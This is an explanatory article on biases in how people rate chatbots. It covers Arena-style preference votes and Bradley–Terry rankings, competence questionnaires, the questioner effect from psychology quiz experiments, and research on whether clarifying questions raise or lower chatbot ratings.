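# Biases in human ratings of chatbots: preference votes and judgements of competence

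## What a chatbot rating measures and when it is biased

A chatbot is a program that answers people in ordinary language. Most current chatbots, such as ChatGPT and Claude, run on a large language model, a system trained on huge collections of text to produce new text. Companies, customers and researchers compare chatbots partly by asking people to judge them. A rater is anyone who judges them, whether a paid annotator, a study participant or an ordinary user.

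People usually rate chatbots in one of two ways. In a preference vote, the rater picks the better of two responses or conversations. In a competence rating, the rater scores on a scale how intelligent, capable, knowledgeable or effective a chatbot seems. Both measure the rater's impression, which can change with an answer's length or its agreement with the rater's views, even when its accuracy stays the same.

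### Preference votes

The best-known collection of preference votes comes from Chatbot Arena, a free public website that university researchers opened in April 2023 and that a company now runs under the name Arena. A visitor types any question or task, and two unnamed models answer side by side. The visitor votes for the better answer and only then sees the models' names, a precaution researchers call blinding. *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) describes the original design, in which an undecided visitor could keep chatting with both models or press "tie" or "both are bad". The steps are much the same today, and the site also draws two new models after each vote, according to Arena's help page *How to Compare AI Models in Battle Mode* (November 2026). Votes from people who already know the names do not count towards the ranking, according to Arena's *FAQ*.

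Chiang and colleagues chose votes over scores because they saw no way to give so many different users a consistent grading standard. Comparing two answers requires less agreement about what a good answer is.

Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown* (2025), the technical report for another leaderboard, describes a variant in which people chat with a model they choose. The software occasionally offers to show a second model's response beside the current one, with both models' names hidden. People can then choose "left preferred", "right preferred", "both good" or "both bad".

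Both sites turn their votes into a ranking with the Bradley–Terry model, a formula that gives each system a single strength score. If systems A and B have strengths a and b, the probability that a rater prefers A is

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(b − a))

Two chatbots of equal strength each have a 50% chance of winning. The software searches for the set of strengths that makes the recorded votes most probable. Until late 2023, Chatbot Arena instead used the Elo system from chess, which updates ratings after every game and gives recent games more weight, which suits players who improve. LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena* (2023), a blog post by the research group that then ran the site, explains the switch: most chatbot versions stay fixed, so the order of the votes should not matter. The group counted a tie as half a win and half a loss.

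Leaderboards still publish the strengths on the Elo scale. *ArtifactArena* (2026), a benchmark that ranks objects designed by AI models through head-to-head games, sets out the conversion. For a gap of d points,

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

With a gap of 40 points, the formula gives 1/(1 + 10^(−0.1)), or about 0.557, so the higher-rated system should win about 56% of decisive votes and lose the other 44%. A gap of 100 points gives 64%, the figure that *RSI Arena* (2026) reports for ratings fitted in Arena's way. Gaps add up, so if A leads B by 40 points and B leads C by 40, the formula predicts that A will beat C 61% of the time.

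A small bias in the votes can move a system many places in a ranking. LMArena's *Arena-Rank*, which introduced the company's public ranking code, included a sample top ten in which the systems ranked second to tenth were within 37 points of each other, so six extra votes in every hundred could have lifted the tenth system to second.

A Bradley–Terry model predicts votes from the differences between chatbots' scores, so adding the same number to every score changes none of its predictions. The scores can therefore show which chatbot's answers raters preferred, but not whether raters thought the answers were good.

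### Competence ratings

Questionnaires ask about one chatbot at a time. Eder, Lechner and Jakesch (2026), in *Effects of Personality- and Opinion-Alignment in Human-AI Interaction*, had 1,000 people in the UK discuss a contested topic with a chatbot for three to five minutes. The participants then marked how far they agreed with three statements:

- "The chatbot is intelligent."
- "The chatbot is capable."
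- "The chatbot is effective."

Answers ran from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Other questionnaires use seven steps. The mean competence rating was 3.86, close to "agree".

Answers to the three items were highly consistent, with a Cronbach's alpha of 0.92 (a measure of consistency whose maximum is 1). This doesn't establish that the items measure what they were meant to, because alpha would be just as high if people agreed with all three statements simply because they enjoyed the conversation.

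A rater scoring a single answer on a scale has no second answer to compare it with, so they have to judge it against a standard from memory. A 4 from someone who has never used a chatbot may not mean the same as a 4 from someone who uses several every day.

### What the ratings are for

Leaderboards are the most visible use of chatbot ratings. Arena's April 2026 policy, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, requires at least 1,000 votes before a model is eligible for a place. Arena then displays the model's score with a margin of error and a range of possible ranks. Buyers choose models from such lists, and providers watch user ratings for signs that a new release is worse (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026, *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*).

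Ratings also influence products before release. The same policy lets developers test several unreleased variants of a model on Arena under anonymous labels, see the results privately and withdraw any variant they choose.

Developers also use human judgements in training. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, raters compare answers and the developer trains the model to produce more answers like the ones they chose. Arena's *How It Works* says that the company shares some of its visitors' feedback with developers for improving models. LMArena, as the company was then called, also told its users that their preferences had already changed how labs train models and which ones they release. The company has an interest in making this claim, though the private testing makes it plausible. A bias in votes puts systems in the wrong order on a leaderboard, but it does more damage in training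 because it changes the systems themselves, as a model learns whatever wins votes.

Finally, researchers use competence ratings as results in their own right, as Eder and colleagues did to study how people respond to chatbots that share their opinions.

### Bias, noise and disagreement

Rating bias is a systematic shift in ratings caused by something other than the quality they are meant to measure, so that quality must be named before a rating can be called biased. Suppose raters prefer answers in short paragraphs. This preference biases ratings meant to measure accuracy, because paragraph length has no bearing on whether an answer's claims are true. It doesn't bias ratings meant to measure reader satisfaction, since short paragraphs are part of what satisfies these readers.

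Elangovan, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *ConSiDERS-The-Human Evaluation Framework*, describe an experiment in which participants preferred a two-level computer menu, although they worked faster and made fewer errors with a one-level menu. Their answers reliably showed which menu they liked, but were a poor measure of usability.

Arena says that it measures preference. By that standard, a vote for the more pleasant answer is valid, and the error is reading the leaderboard as a ranking of accuracy. But preference is also hard to define, because a person who wants a correct answer may unknowingly vote for a wrong one and would vote differently after checking.

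Random noise is a separate problem from bias. Raters misread answers, press the wrong button or, as Elangovan and colleagues note, give the same item a different score a few minutes later. These errors fall in both directions and largely cancel out as votes accumulate. If two systems are equally strong, the measured win rate will usually lie between 47% and 53% after 1,000 votes, and between 49.7% and 50.3% after 100,000. A bias of six percentage points, however, does not shrink with more votes. The margin of error on a leaderboard covers only the noise, so a biased score can look very precise.

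Raters may also want different things. One wants a quick answer and another wants the reasoning, and both report their preference correctly. A 50% win rate can therefore mean that raters see no difference or that they are evenly split between opposite preferences. Such disagreement leads to bias when the raters differ from the people whose opinions the rating is meant to measure. In Scale AI's pool, 88.6% of users had a college degree and the median age was 31, so their votes may be a poor guide to what retired people prefer, even if they describe people like themselves very well.

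### Experiments and existing votes

One way to test whether a feature biases ratings is to run an experiment. Researchers change the feature, keep the rest of the content the same and randomly assign raters to the versions. With enough raters, random assignment evens out the differences between the groups, so a gap in the ratings must come from the change.

Eder and colleagues instructed GPT-5 to argue for or against a motion, such as higher taxes for the rich, and to sound either outgoing or reserved. They randomly assigned each participant to one of the four combinations, a crossed design that lets researchers separate the effects of the two features. Participants without a leaning on the topic rated the two sides almost equally competent, at an estimated 3.84 for the version arguing in favour and 3.88 for the version arguing against. Supporters and opponents of a motion each gave higher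 competence ratings to the version that agreed with them. If the ratings are meant to measure competence, this is a bias, because the same chatbot's score depended on the rater's opinion of the motion.

Opinions had a modest effect, explaining about 4% of the variation in competence ratings. The chatbot's replies also varied somewhat between supporters and opponents, because the two groups wrote different things and the chatbot responded to what they wrote. Fixed texts would remove that problem but make the exchange less like ordinary use. The effect was established in one short chat, on five topics and with one model, so it may be weaker or stronger elsewhere.

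The other approach is to search existing votes for patterns, usually with a regression, which estimates how the outcome changes with one feature while the other recorded features are held equal. Its advantages are scale and realism. In Scale AI's data, responses 2,000 tokens (short pieces of text) longer than the rival response won 67% of the time, and those 2,000 tokens shorter won 20%. Length may be a confound here, meaning a feature that differs between the systems and also affects ratings, so that its effect is mistaken for a difference in quality. Leaderboards use this kind of regression for style control, which estimates each system's strength with length and formatting held equal.

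A regression can adjust only for what someone recorded. Arena's software picks the two models, which allows a fair comparison between whole models, but it doesn't randomly assign the length of their answers. Length varies along with everything else the developer built into the model, and a longer answer may win because it contains more useful information. Scale AI's users tended to favour responses that took longer to load, perhaps because they took the wait as a sign of careful work. The company conceded that features missing from its regression could also explain the pattern.

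Selecting votes carefully can rule out some explanations for a change in ratings. Chen and colleagues analysed 1.26 million Chatbot Arena votes, from May 2023 to August 2024, on pairs of models whose versions never changed. For the same pair, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month, from a base averaging 17.1%. Because the models were fixed, the cause had to be the voters, their prompts or the site. The rise persisted when the researchers compared votes by the same person over time, looked within periods between interface changes, and adjusted for the language and difficulty of the prompts. The stronger model's share of decisive votes showed no trend in 2024.

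The most likely explanation is that people came to expect more as chatbots improved. A vote of "both are bad" is an absolute judgement in a system otherwise based on comparisons, and these judgements drifted while the comparisons held steady. Competence ratings can probably drift in the same way, because they depend entirely on a standard the rater remembers. However, the study was not an experiment. Its data included labels for the prompts but not their text, and identified voters by network address, which several people can share.

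### Halo effect and processing fluency

Two findings from psychology help explain why features such as tone or layout can affect judgements of other qualities. The halo effect is the tendency for one good trait, or a good overall impression, to raise judgements of other traits. For example, a rater who likes a chatbot's friendly manner may also score its medical facts more highly without checking them. Processing fluency is how easily the mind takes in information, and text that is easy to read tends to seem truer. A false claim can seem more believable in a plain sentence than in a tangled one.

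Elangovan and colleagues argue that both matter a great deal for chatbots, because language models write smoothly whether or not their facts are right. Their position paper draws on earlier psychology and includes no test of the effects on chatbot raters, so it gives reason to expect a bias but does not measure its size. Nine of the 19 papers they sampled from leading medical journals followed the practice they criticise, using rating scales based on the rater's perception to judge whether a model's output was factually correct and complete. They recommend splitting each answer into single facts and having raters check these one by one, which reduces the influence of the prose on the verdict.

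## The quiz experiment: why whoever asks the questions seems to know more

Some chatbots mostly answer questions, while others, such as tutors and interviewers, mostly ask them. This difference may affect how knowledgeable a chatbot seems. Psychologists have found that when one person questions another, people tend to judge the questioner as more knowledgeable, even if the roles were assigned at random. This is called the questioner effect.

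### The 1977 experiment

The effect first appeared in a quiz game at Stanford University. Ross, Amabile and Steinmetz (*Social Roles, Social Control, and Biases in Social-Perception Processes*, 1977) recruited 18 pairs of men and 18 pairs of women, and randomly assigned one member of each pair to be the questioner and the other to be the contestant. Questioners wrote ten challenging general-knowledge questions from whatever they happened to know, then put them to their partner and said after each answer whether it was right. Contestants got about four in ten right.

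Afterwards, both people rated their own and their partner's general knowledge compared with that of other students. In a second experiment, observers watched a quiz and rated both people.

In the control pairs, the questioner read out questions that an earlier questioner had written, so the questions did not draw on the reader's own knowledge. Contestants thought the questioner was more knowledgeable when the questioner had written the questions than when someone else had.

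Russell (1992), in *The Correspondence Bias*, a master's thesis from Massey University in New Zealand, describes how the 1977 ratings differed by role when questioners wrote their own questions:

| Who gave the rating | Questioner's knowledge | Contestant's knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Contestants | Well above average | Well below average |
| Observers | Exceptional | Average |
| Questioners | Average | Average |

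Later accounts disagree about the last row. Peturson, Cramer and Pomerleau, in *Attributional Errors and Gender Stereotypes*, write that questioners also considered themselves more knowledgeable than their contestants. The evidence favours Russell's version. Gibbins and Walker (1996), in *Social roles, social norms, and Self-presentation in the quiz effect*, define the effect as one that contestants show but questioners do not, and they found it again in Australian participants who rated a quiz that had already taken place.

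### Why the questioner has an advantage

Questioners choose what to ask, and they ask only about things they know. The quiz therefore exposes gaps in the contestants' knowledge but not in the questioners'.

This advantage can be large even when two people know the same amount. Suppose Anna and Ben each know a random 400 of the 1,000 difficult facts that a quiz could cover. Anna writes ten questions from her 400 and can answer all ten. Ben has a 40% chance of knowing each answer, so he gets four right on average, about the score of the contestants in 1977. If they swap roles, Ben can answer all ten and Anna gets four on average. If someone else picks ten of the 1,000 facts at random, each of them gets four on average. The gap between ten and four therefore comes entirely from the choice of questions. With real questioners the gap may be even larger, because they look for facts that other people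 are unlikely to know.

The quiz gave Anna no opportunity to fail, which a rater would see by taking into account how the questions were chosen. Ross and colleagues concluded that people do not take this into account enough. According to Russell, they also had everyday relationships in mind. A teacher can show off knowledge and hide gaps in it, while a student has little chance to do either.

Lee Ross used the name "fundamental attribution error" for the wider tendency to explain behaviour too much by someone's character or ability and too little by the situation. Many psychologists prefer the term "correspondence bias", which refers more narrowly to inferring a trait or attitude that matches what a person did. Jones and Harris published the first evidence in 1967. They showed people statements arguing for a position and told them that the writer had been given no choice of side. Readers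 still tended to think that the writer believed the argument.

One explanation, which the psychologist Daniel Gilbert and his colleagues developed in the 1980s, divides the judgement into three steps. An observer first identifies what someone is doing ("she is asking hard questions"), then infers a trait ("she knows a lot") and finally corrects for the situation ("but she chose the questions"). The first two steps take little effort, but the third takes deliberate thought, so people may skip it when they are busy or already have an explanation that satisfies them.

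This account also explains the questioners' own ratings. They had just spent several minutes searching their memories for suitable questions, and they knew how much they had left out because they were unsure of it. Contestants and observers saw only the ten questions that resulted. Many observers could not answer the questions either, which gave them another reason to be impressed.

### Who wrote the questions, and how many the contestant got right

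Russell tested whether the effect depends on who seems to have written the questions and on how many the contestant gets right. She showed each of 100 psychology students one of four videos of a re-enacted quiz between two women. In two videos, the questioner appeared to write the questions herself. In the other two, the experimenter handed them to her. The contestant answered either four or six of the ten questions correctly. The experimenter had written all the questions, and they were the same in every video.

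The students rated each woman's general knowledge from 0 to 100 relative to an average first-year student's, so Russell treated 50 as neutral. She called the gap between the two ratings the "questioner superiority effect".

| Apparent source of the questions | Correct answers | Questioner's rating | Contestant's rating | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questioner | 4 | 66.66 | 45.20 | 21.46 |
| Questioner | 6 | 75.20 | 61.04 | 14.16 |
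| Experimenter | 4 | 49.64 | 37.14 | 12.50 |
| Experimenter | 6 | 54.73 | 55.51 | −0.78 |

The gap disappeared when the experimenter supplied the questions and the contestant got six right. A small difference favoured the contestant, but it could easily have been due to chance.

When students thought the experimenter had supplied the questions, they rated the questioner 17 to 20 points lower, which brought her close to average. They therefore gave her credit for apparently having written the questions, and little or none for reading them aloud and announcing the answers.

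The contestant's rating depended mainly on her score. Two more correct answers raised it by 16 points in one pair of videos and by 18 in the other. This explains the 12.5-point gap that remained when the experimenter supplied the questions and the contestant got four right. Students rated the questioner as average and marked the contestant down. Russell suggests that students are used to a pass mark of 50%, so four out of ten looked like a fail. A gap between two ratings can come from overrating one person or underrating the other, and a study that reports only the gap doesn't show which happened.

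Raters also made some allowance for the contestant's position. They rated her higher for the same score on the same questions when the questioner seemed to have written them, by eight points when she got four right and by about six points when she got six right. In interviews after the ratings, 24 of the 40 students who considered the quiz a poor guide to the contestant's knowledge said this was because the questions came from the questioner's own store of facts. These students understood the problem that Ross and colleagues had accused raters of overlooking, although the allowance was too small to close the gap.

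Of the 50 students who saw a video in which the experimenter supplied the questions, 17 declined to rate one or both women, compared with two of the 50 who saw the other videos. Those who declined probably realised that they had learned nothing about the questioner, so the ratings in the lower half of the table come from students who were more willing to judge on little evidence. The 12.5-point gap is based on only 14 people and may overstate what the whole group thought.

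Russell reviews earlier experiments on the source of the questions, which had conflicting results. In a 1985 experiment by Davies, participants who knew before the quiz that someone else had supplied the questions showed no questioner effect. Those who found out only afterwards still showed a reduced effect, perhaps because they had already formed an impression and did not fully revise it. Hui and Ip (1989) also revealed the source afterwards, but this made no difference. Telling people that the contestant had beaten the questioner in a later written quiz did reduce the effect. Explaining why the evidence was poor seems to have reduced the effect less than giving new evidence about what the two people knew.

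The difficulty of the questions matters too. In the 1977 experiment, women unexpectedly wrote harder questions than men, their partners got fewer right, and the questioner effect was larger. Peturson and colleagues describe a 2003 experiment by Gawronski in which participants, who had to consider how hard the questions were, judged contestants who missed difficult questions to be more knowledgeable than those who missed easy ones. Difficulty also affected their judgements of the quizmaster. Evidently, people can take the situation into account when something directs their attention to it.

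### Whether the raters are making a mistake

There is a reasonable case for thinking the questioner is knowledgeable, since somebody with little general knowledge would struggle to write ten hard questions on varied subjects in ten minutes. Of the 50 students in Russell's study who believed that the questioner had written the questions, 27 thought the quiz was a useful guide to her knowledge. They mostly mentioned the questions' difficulty and range of topics, and nine mentioned how quickly she had written them.

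*Successes of the Intuitive Psychologist* (Walker, Christenfeld and Vul, 2019) gives the most developed version of this objection. Observers might rate the questioner higher because they ignore the roles, or because they take the roles into account but misjudge the size of the questioner's advantage. Across five studies, observers' judgements were consistent with the second explanation, and observers estimated the size of the advantage surprisingly well.

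Random assignment limits this defence. If chance assigns the roles in many pairs, questioners will know no more than contestants on average. Accurate raters might still place some questioners well above or below their partners, but the average ratings of the two groups would be about equal. A consistent gap in favour of questioners is therefore a rating bias, even if each rater reasoned sensibly. An error is harder to show in a staged quiz like Russell's, where everyone saw the same two women. Nobody could say how much a person who really had written those questions would know, so a rating of 75 might have been about right for her.

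The disagreement affects how the bias could be corrected. If observers reason well from incomplete information, telling them beforehand who wrote the questions should largely correct their ratings, as it did in Davies's experiment. If they ignore roles, they would ignore that information too. The results on supplied questions favour the first explanation, at least when observers are told beforehand.

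Gibbins and Walker suggest another explanation, that contestants are being modest. Someone who has got six questions wrong in front of a stranger may find it polite to praise the stranger's knowledge and play down their own. When Gibbins and Walker asked people to predict performance in a future quiz instead of rating past behaviour, they found no evidence of the effect. If contestants had really believed that the questioner knew more, they should have expected the questioner to do better in the future quiz.

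Modesty could explain why contestants rated themselves so low, but it is a poor explanation for the ratings by observers, who were judging two strangers. Asking for a prediction may also make people think harder about what each person knows. Either way, the result suggests that asking raters how many questions they expect a person to get right may be safer than relying on their general impression of the person's knowledge.

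Asking for a rating may also create part of the effect. Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky pointed out that people expect the information an experimenter gives them to be relevant. Participants who watch a quiz and then receive a form about general knowledge may conclude that they are supposed to base their ratings on the quiz. Russell's interviews give this some support. Of the 50 students who thought the questioner had written the questions, 23 said that the quiz was not useful for judging her. Those among the 23 who gave a rating still put her at about 59 on average when the contestant got four questions right and about 71 when the contestant got six. They may have been reluctant to leave the question blank, or may have seen the flaw in the evidence only when the interviewer asked about it. A form that asks people to rate a chatbot's competence after one short conversation similarly suggests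 that the conversation is enough to judge by.

The effect may also be confined to the subjects that come up. When Sumpton and Gregson (1981) asked people about areas of knowledge that the quiz had not covered, the ratings of questioners and contestants were almost identical. Russell counts this as evidence against a general bias. It certainly suggests that the questioner's advantage spreads less readily from one subject to another, say from history to chemistry, than a halo effect would.

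Finally, listeners don't credit every questioner with the same knowledge. Peturson and colleagues played 128 students a recording of a quiz on either football or footwear fashion, with a male or a female quizmaster. None of the three contestants got any of the six questions right. On a five-point scale, the students rated the male quizmaster's knowledge at 3.35 on average and the female quizmaster's at 2.81. Men gave the female quizmaster 2.42, while women gave her 3.18. Her ratings were also lower for football than for fashion, whereas the male quizmaster's barely differed between the two topics. The results show that the advantage of asking the questions depends on the listener's expectations about the person asking them, but they don't show how large that advantage was, because the students did not rate the contestants.

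### A stronger correspondence bias towards robots

Research on robots gives some reason to think that people make similar mistakes about machines. In *Does the Correspondence Bias Apply to Social Robots?*, Edwards and Edwards (2022) adapted the older experiments on assigned opinions. They randomly assigned US adults to watch a one-minute speech for or against legalising medical marijuana, and analysed answers from 231 of them. The speaker was either a graduate assistant or Pepper, a humanoid robot. The researchers told viewers either that the speaker had chosen the position or that someone had assigned it. Viewers then estimated what the speaker truly believed, from 1 (opposes legalisation) to 7 (supports it).

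When the human speaker's position was assigned, viewers' estimates of the speaker's beliefs averaged 5.31 after the speech in favour and 4.00 after the speech against, a gap of 1.31 points. For the robot, the averages were 5.63 and 2.48, a gap of 3.15. Viewers were also more confident in their judgements of the robot. If viewers had fully allowed for the assignment, the two speeches would have led to the same estimate, because an assigned speech is not evidence of the speaker's beliefs.

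The larger gap came almost entirely from the speech against legalisation. That position is unpopular in the United States, where about nine in ten people support medical use. A viewer who hears a person argue against it on instruction can reasonably guess that the person privately agrees with the majority, but has no similar reason to guess this about a robot. It is also unclear what a robot's true belief would be if it differed from the speech in its program. So some of the extra bias towards the robot may be a reasonable response to an odd question.

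Viewers did take some account of the robot's situation. They formed a better overall impression of it when someone had assigned it the unpopular speech than when it had supposedly chosen the speech itself, but they made no such distinction for the human. More importantly, Edwards and Edwards studied the attitudes that viewers attributed to a speaker, in an experiment with no quiz and no difference in roles. The experiment supports the general idea that people read a machine's behaviour as a sign of what the machine is like, but it does not measure how much more knowledgeable a machine seems when it asks the questions.

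### What this could mean for chatbots

None of these experiments had a chatbot as questioner or contestant, so applying their results to chatbots is an inference. The effect may be weaker for chatbots. Writing ten difficult questions in ten minutes is impressive for a student, but few people would be surprised that a chatbot could do it in seconds. Many users also assume already that chatbots have read almost everything, which leaves less room for a quiz to raise their opinion. But a chatbot that asks the questions would have the same basic advantage as a human questioner. It can stay on subjects where it is reliable, and the rater sees none of the questions it would have got wrong.

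This bias is most likely to distort comparisons between a tutoring bot and an answering bot. A school might try out two history chatbots that run on the same language model. The first sets ten questions on the French Revolution, marks the answers and explains the mistakes. The second answers whatever students ask and gets some answers wrong. Students may then rate the tutor as more knowledgeable, although both bots have the same underlying knowledge. The bot's role would be a confound, and separating it from ability would take an experiment that varies both.

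Russell's results suggest that the tutor's advantage would depend on where students think the questions came from. A bot that visibly reads from a textbook's question bank should get less credit than one that seems to make up its own questions. Most users can't tell which kind they are using. They may also be unable to tell when the tutor has marked a correct answer wrong, and the tutor's mistake would then count against the student.

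A bot that interviews job applicants should benefit less from asking the questions. A quizmaster shows knowledge by confirming or correcting each answer, but the bot may ask only about applicants' experience and never say anything that could be right or wrong. Gaps in its knowledge stay hidden as well as a tutor's do, but it displays much less knowledge. The quiz experiments give little guidance on questions like these, because their questioners always had the answers.

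Roles can also work against a chatbot. A specialist who tests one with ten hard questions from their own field is in the position of the 1977 questioner, and the chatbot is the contestant. If the specialist publishes the conversation, readers see the chatbot fail on questions the specialist chose, but they don't see the specialist tested. The failures are real and may matter a great deal to other people in that field, but they are a poor basis for comparing how much the specialist and the chatbot know in general.

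The effect should matter much less in a vote between two chatbots that answer the same prompt, as on Chatbot Arena. Both are contestants there, and the visitor asks the questions. Suppose that being the contestant lowers a chatbot's apparent strength by some amount r. Only the difference between strengths counts in the Bradley–Terry model, and

(b − r) − (a − r) = b − a

so the penalty cancels out. It would not cancel if one chatbot asked and the other answered, but the quiz experiments used rating scales and cannot show how many votes the questioner's role would be worth.

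Even when both chatbots get the same prompt, the bias cancels out only if both answer it. If one replies with a clarifying question, the two no longer have quite the same role. But asking what the user means also shows that the chatbot doesn't know, whereas a quizmaster never has to reveal ignorance.

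## Chatbots that ask before they answer

Suppose someone asks two chatbots, "How long is a football match?" One answers "90 minutes", which is right for soccer. The other asks, "Do you mean soccer or American football?" The first chatbot has guessed the sport, so its answer will be wrong for people who mean American football, which has 60 minutes of playing time. The second reply misleads nobody, but it doesn't answer the question yet.

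Whether raters prefer a clarifying question or a direct answer may depend on when they vote. Developers usually show raters a conversation and ask them to rank possible next replies (single-turn labelling), so the raters never see what a clarifying question would have led to. In *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024) suspect that such raters tend to prefer a complete answer that assumes one meaning, and that this is why chatbots trained on their choices so rarely ask. Zhang and colleagues did not measure the tendency itself.

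A bias against clarifying questions could arise even with careful raters. If three of five raters mean soccer by "football" and two mean American football, the first three vote for "90 minutes", because it is correct and the question would only delay them. The other two vote for the question. The guess wins by three votes to two, although it gives two people a wrong answer and the question could have led all five to the right one.

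### Judging the answer that follows

Zhang and colleagues propose double-turn labelling, in which raters vote one exchange later:

1. The model writes several possible replies to a request, including clarifying questions and a direct answer.
2. Each rater responds to each clarifying question according to what they meant.
3. The model reads that response and writes a final answer.
4. The rater checks whether the final answer is the one they wanted. They judge the direct answer as it stands.
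5. The replies are ranked by the share of raters who got the answer they wanted. If a question and a direct answer tie, the direct answer ranks higher.

With k raters, the score of a reply is

score = (1/k) × (m₁ + m₂ + … + mₖ)

where m is 1 for a rater who got the answer they wanted and 0 for one who did not. In the football example, the guess scores 3/5, or 0.6, and the question scores 1 if the model then answers correctly. A useless question, such as whether to include extra time, would leave the model guessing about the sport. It would probably also score 0.6, and the tie rule would put the direct answer ahead.

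The method accounts for the user's time only through the tie rule. A question that raises the score from 0.98 to 1 still rates higher than a direct answer, although 98 people in 100 would have been better off without it. The method also leaves out a third kind of reply, which gives both answers at once ("90 minutes for soccer, 60 for American football"). Zhang and colleagues suggest that this may sometimes be the best choice.

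They tested the method with simulated raters. People had supplied the acceptable answers in two existing datasets: NQ-Open, which consists of real Google searches, and AmbigQA, which adds answers for other interpretations of the same questions. The researchers turned each acceptable answer into one simulated user who wanted that answer. During training, a language model wrote the user's response to each clarifying question, and a program checked whether the final answer matched the stored one. All the preference labels came from this simulation. GPT-4 simulated the users in the final test.

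The test used 1,960 AmbigQA questions, 1,172 of them ambiguous. The table gives F1 scores out of 100, which combine the share of a model's answers that were correct with the share of the acceptable answers it found.

| How the model was trained | Llama 2 | Llama 3 | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| To answer directly | 21.1 | 24.8 | 21.1 |
| To ask, from examples only | 25.9 | 31.5 | 28.8 |
| To ask, with single-turn preferences | 28.3 | 30.9 | 29.5 |
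| To ask, with double-turn preferences | 32.8 | 36.5 | 33.9 |
| To choose whether to ask, with double-turn preferences | 24.3 | 29.1 | 24.6 |

Double-turn preferences beat single-turn preferences by 4.4 to 5.6 points. The single-turn preferences came from an existing reward model, a program that predicts which reply a rater would choose. Here it only ranked clarifying questions against each other, so the result shows that single-turn preferences are a poor guide to which question is useful, not that they favour guesses over questions.

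The gains may also be smaller with real people. Llama 2's score on unambiguous questions rose from 31.0 to 38.3 when double-turn preferences replaced single-turn ones, even though these questions had only one accepted answer. Zhang and colleagues take this as a sign that clarifying questions help models find correct answers in general. But the simulated users knew the answer they were looking for. Although the researchers discarded any response that contained it, the remaining responses could still give strong hints that a person who doesn't know the answer couldn't give.

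Models that could choose whether to ask did so a little more than half the time and scored much lower than those that always asked. Llama 2's decisions about when to answer directly were right 61.9% of the time, compared with 55.4% for random choices made at the same rate.

Visitors to Chatbot Arena can vote at once or keep chatting, so a ranking may mix quick judgements with ones made after a longer conversation. The rank of a chatbot that asks questions could depend partly on how patient the visitors are.

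### When questions put people off

Asking questions can lower a chatbot's rating even when people judge the whole conversation. Srinivas, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Substance over Style*, had 31 people talk to five health-coaching chatbots in random order and then rank them. All five ran on Gemini 1.5 Pro but had different instructions. The table shows the percentage of people who ranked each chatbot first or second. If people had ranked the chatbots at random, the expected figure for each would be 40%.

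| Coaching style | Ranked first or second |
|---|---|
| Some questions, then timely advice (two chatbots) | 61% and 58% |
| Mostly advice | 42% |
| Long questioning before any advice (two chatbots) | 35% and 3% |

People broke off 58% and 71% of their conversations with the two chatbots that questioned them at length, compared with 16% to 26% of their conversations with the others. Only one person in 31 placed the lower-rated of those two chatbots in the top two for credibility. One participant complained that the conversation felt one-sided.

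This looks like the reverse of the questioner effect, but the coaches that kept asking questions showed much less knowledge than a quizmaster does. The lack of advice probably hurt their ratings more than the questions did, since the two most popular coaches also asked questions.

In *Partnering with Generative AI* (2025), an experiment with 486 people, chatbots that led the work improved the quality of people's ideas but weakened their sense that the ideas were their own. Such chatbots could therefore score higher when people rate the ideas but lower when they rate the experience.

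The purpose of the conversation matters too, because people expect an interviewer to ask questions. In *GUIDELLM*, Duan, Zhao and colleagues (2025) built a chatbot that interviews people about their lives and then writes their autobiography. They compared it with GPT-4o, also instructed to act as an interviewer. Forty-five people talked to each chatbot, in random order, for eight minutes about a happy childhood memory. The chatbots were nicknamed Breeze and Echo so that participants wouldn't know which was which.

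| Measure | Preferred GuideLLM | Preferred GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Fluency | 40% | 33% |
| Identification (a measure adapted from research on therapy chatbots) | 53% | 42% |
| Comforting | 31% | 40% |

The rest called it a tie. With 45 people, each gap is only three to five votes and could easily be due to chance. People who used AI at least four days a week tended to prefer GuideLLM's conversation, and some praised its more personal questions. Both chatbots were interviewers, so the study compares two ways of asking questions and can't show whether asking questions raises ratings.

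The GuideLLM study gives a reason to be careful with simulated raters. When GPT-4 judged interviews with simulated people, it rated GuideLLM more comforting than GPT-4o in 95% of comparisons for one autobiography and 80% for another. Human participants found GPT-4o slightly more comforting. Their interviews were much shorter and covered a single topic, so the two results aren't directly comparable, but the AI judge would have been a poor guide to what these people felt.

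### Questions that lead to a better answer

A chatbot that asks may get higher ratings simply because it learns something useful. *Follow-Up Questions Improve Generative AI Output and User Experience* (Tix, 2024), a doctoral dissertation from the University of Hawai‘i, comes close to isolating this benefit. Participants requested a short document, such as a letter or a proposal, and answered three questions about it. The software then wrote one version using their answers and another using only the original request.

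In a pilot study with eight people, the two versions had nearly identical average scores on five-point scales, but several people said they preferred the version based on their answers. Some who saw that version second said they would have scored the first one lower if they had known what the second would be like. For the main study, Tix therefore showed the two versions side by side, in random positions, and asked participants to choose between them. Participants did not know how the versions differed.

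The main study collected 71 comparisons from 65 people. Participants preferred the version that used the answers in 41 comparisons and the other version in 25, and had no preference in five. Tix reports a p-value of 0.028, meaning that a lead this large would be unlikely if people had no real preference. However, that figure counts only leads in the expected direction. The usual two-sided test gives about 0.07, so the evidence is weaker than the reported value suggests.

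The lead also shrank after people could request changes. Among the 36 pairs that someone revised, 18 participants preferred the version based on the answers and 13 preferred the other. Asking for changes afterwards may bring much of the same benefit as answering questions beforehand. But the participants had already seen the questions, which may have helped them ask for better changes.

Everyone answered the questions before seeing either document, so any goodwill from being asked should have applied to both. The preference must therefore come from the documents. The participants' answers may not explain all of it, because Tix also told the model to include "creative original insights" in the version that used them and gave no such instruction for the other.

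Participants' comments suggest that simply being asked questions affected how they saw the AI. One wrote, before seeing any document, that the questions made them "feel confident that the AI will write a better letter". In the exit survey, 42 of the 65 people agreed that the AI seemed more engaged with their problem because it asked. Without a group that received no questions, the study can't show how much being asked changed their ratings.

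### Credit for asking

Older research on search engines suggests the same. A survey of the field, *Interactions with Generative Information Retrieval Systems* (2024), describes a study of voice search in which clarifying questions improved people's experience even when they did not improve the system's performance. *Why Bother Me Again?* (2026) cites interviews in which users said such questions made them confident that the search engine understood what they wanted.

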